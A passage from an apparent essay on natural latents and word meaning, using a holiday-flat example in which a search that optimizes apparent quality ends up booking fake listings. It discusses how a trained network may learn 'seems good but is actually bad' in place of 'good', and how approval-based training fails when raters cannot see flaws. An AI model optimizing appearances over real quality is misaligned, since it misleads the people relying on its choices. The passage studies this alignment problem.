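|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the heating qualifies if one sensor has to be enough, but both lights also qualify if most pairs of sensors have to be enough. The choice of sample size now determines which latents qualify, as the choice of division did before.

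The objection is right that a choice remains, but something has still been gained. People with similar eyes looking at the same scene already share most of their raw data, whereas they would have no reason to share an arbitrary sorting of its possible states. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests that two agents can most easily share the observables in a latent's definition, because these are out in the world, while each agent's probabilities are internal and complicated. Wentworth and Lorell similarly advise agents who want to communicate to look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those, though matching the words to the parts remains hard.

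### When a small difference is costly

Even two bits of ambiguity can matter, because the harm from a wrong choice doesn't depend on how many bits it would have taken to avoid it. A commenter on the theory gave a worrying example. Suppose "good" is a natural concept and a trained network has learned it. "Seems good but is actually bad" may be natural too, and so may any number of combinations of the two. Someone who searches the network for "good" could easily find one of those instead.

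The two concepts can belong to different divisions of the same system. For example, the photographs and the description of a holiday flat share information about how good the flat looks, while the experiences of two guests share information about how good it is. For nearly all flats, how good the flat looks agrees with how good it is.

Suppose honest listings for flats are equally likely to be worth any whole number of points from 1 to 100, and look exactly as good as they are. One listing in 1,000 is a fake. It looks worth 101 points but is worth nothing, because the flat doesn't exist. Across all listings, the correlation between looks and real quality is 0.994. A computer program searches some of the listings and books the one that looks best.

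| Listings searched | Chance of at least one fake | Average worth if it chooses by looks | Average worth if it chooses by real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | below 0.1 | 100.0 |

A program that chooses by looks does best if it stops after about 30 listings, when it scores 94 points on average. Searching further makes the result worse, and a program that searches very thoroughly almost always books a flat that doesn't exist.

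The damage depends on where the two scores differ as well as how often. If fakes were equally likely to look worth any number from 1 to 100, a search of 10,000 listings would end in a fake only about one time in 1,000. Choosing by apparent worth fails so badly here because the fakes have the highest apparent worth, and a thorough search always ends up with the highest.

In this example, anyone who knows how good a listing looks can also work out its real quality by replacing 101 with 0, and can reverse the step. The two scores are therefore equivalent latents, and the uniqueness theorem counts them as one. That is reasonable for prediction, but it isn't enough when the aim is to get more of something, just as "maximize the temperature" and "maximize the coldness" are opposite instructions about equivalent latents. Somebody who gives a machine a goal has to specify which values are desirable,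 and uniqueness up to relabelling can't supply that.

Fakes that look exactly like the best honest flats would be harder still, because no relabelling of the looks would expose them.

The commenter who raised the problem expected it to be easy for some concepts, such as "diamond", and much harder for others, such as "human values". The commenter also speculated that "good" might have a much larger effect on a network's activations than "seems good but isn't", so further training would pick up "good" first. If so, the size of each concept's effect would help to select between them, but that size would presumably depend on how often each concept was needed in the training data.

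### Asking about the right case

People's answers about ordinary flats won't reveal whether they mean real quality or looks. Someone asking about randomly chosen listings would need 693 of them for an even chance of including a fake, and 2,995 for a 95 per cent chance. A single question about a known fake would show which one people mean. Contrasting cases can also identify the level of a word like "dog", but "good" has an extra requirement.

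The person who answers has to know that the flat doesn't exist. If they see only the photographs, they will call the flat good whether they care about real quality or looks. The flat is good under only one of the two candidates, but the answer doesn't show which one the person means. Anyone who trains a system on people's approval has the same problem whenever those people can't see what is wrong.

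A change of mind can reveal more about what a person meant than their first answer. After learning that the flat is a fake, a person who called it good will say they were mistaken if they meant real quality, but not if they meant looks. In one online debate, a defender of Wentworth's approach used this point to answer the objection that human concepts are too rough to match any single pattern in the world. The defender argued that people revise their idea of what they value as they learn more, and that they are referring to the pattern these revisions are heading towards.

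This is convincing for the flats, because everyone who learns the facts makes the same correction. It is less convincing where people could learn the same facts and reach different conclusions. A critic in that debate replied that a person who would use a word differently in two worlds may have two related concepts, one for each world. Someone from the land of firs who meets acacias might say "so those are trees too" or "so those aren't trees", and wouldn't be admitting a mistake in either case.

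Sometimes a listener has no usable question to ask, because the cases where the candidates differ may never have occurred or may be too dangerous to create. The listener can then keep several candidates in mind and avoid acting where they differ. In the flat example, the program would refuse any listing that looks better than every flat a guest has confirmed. If guests have already confirmed a flat worth 100 points, this rule doesn't worsen the result of a large search. It would worsen the result a lot if some honestly listed flats really were better than any seen before, because the program would refuse those too.

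### Words that cover several levels

The assumption so far, that a word names exactly one latent, may be too strict. Some words, such as "fir", plausibly name several latents at once, each at a different scale.

A word may also name one thing that appears in many settings. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* grew out of the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, when each seems to be a natural latent over the parts of its own object. Its theorem shows that a latent that is natural, in a suitably robust way, over a mixture of several situations is also natural in each one. If colour is such a latent over a mixture of markers and cars, then a single word can name it in both. A listener could therefore narrow the search by discarding any latent that is natural in only one of the settings where people use the word.

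Other words seem to shift from one remark to the next, as the farmer's "place" can. Nothing is wrong with the farmer's concept, but the listener has to work out what the word refers to each time. If "conditions in the building" always names the same one of the four latents, the listener needs two bits to identify it, and only once. If the speaker uses it for the heating in 70 per cent of remarks and for each of the other three latents in 10 per cent, the listener has about 1.4 bits to work out from the context of every new remark.

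Or the phrase might cover all four latents at once, with no fact about which one the speaker means. Suppose the heating and each of the two lights are equally likely to be on or off on any day, whatever they were the day before. When someone says that conditions have changed since yesterday, the four readings agree on five days out of eight. On four of those days the heating has changed, so the remark is true on every reading, and on the fifth nothing has changed, so it is false on every reading. On the other three days, one or both lights have changed but the heating has not, and the readings disagree.

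How much those three days matter depends on what the phrase is for. If the owner has asked a caretaker to phone whenever conditions change, the caretaker can phone on any day when they have changed under at least one reading, and at worst will make a few unnecessary calls. But if the owner asks for conditions to stay the same and also wants the lights off in empty rooms, the caretaker can't satisfy every reading and has to ask whether the lights count.
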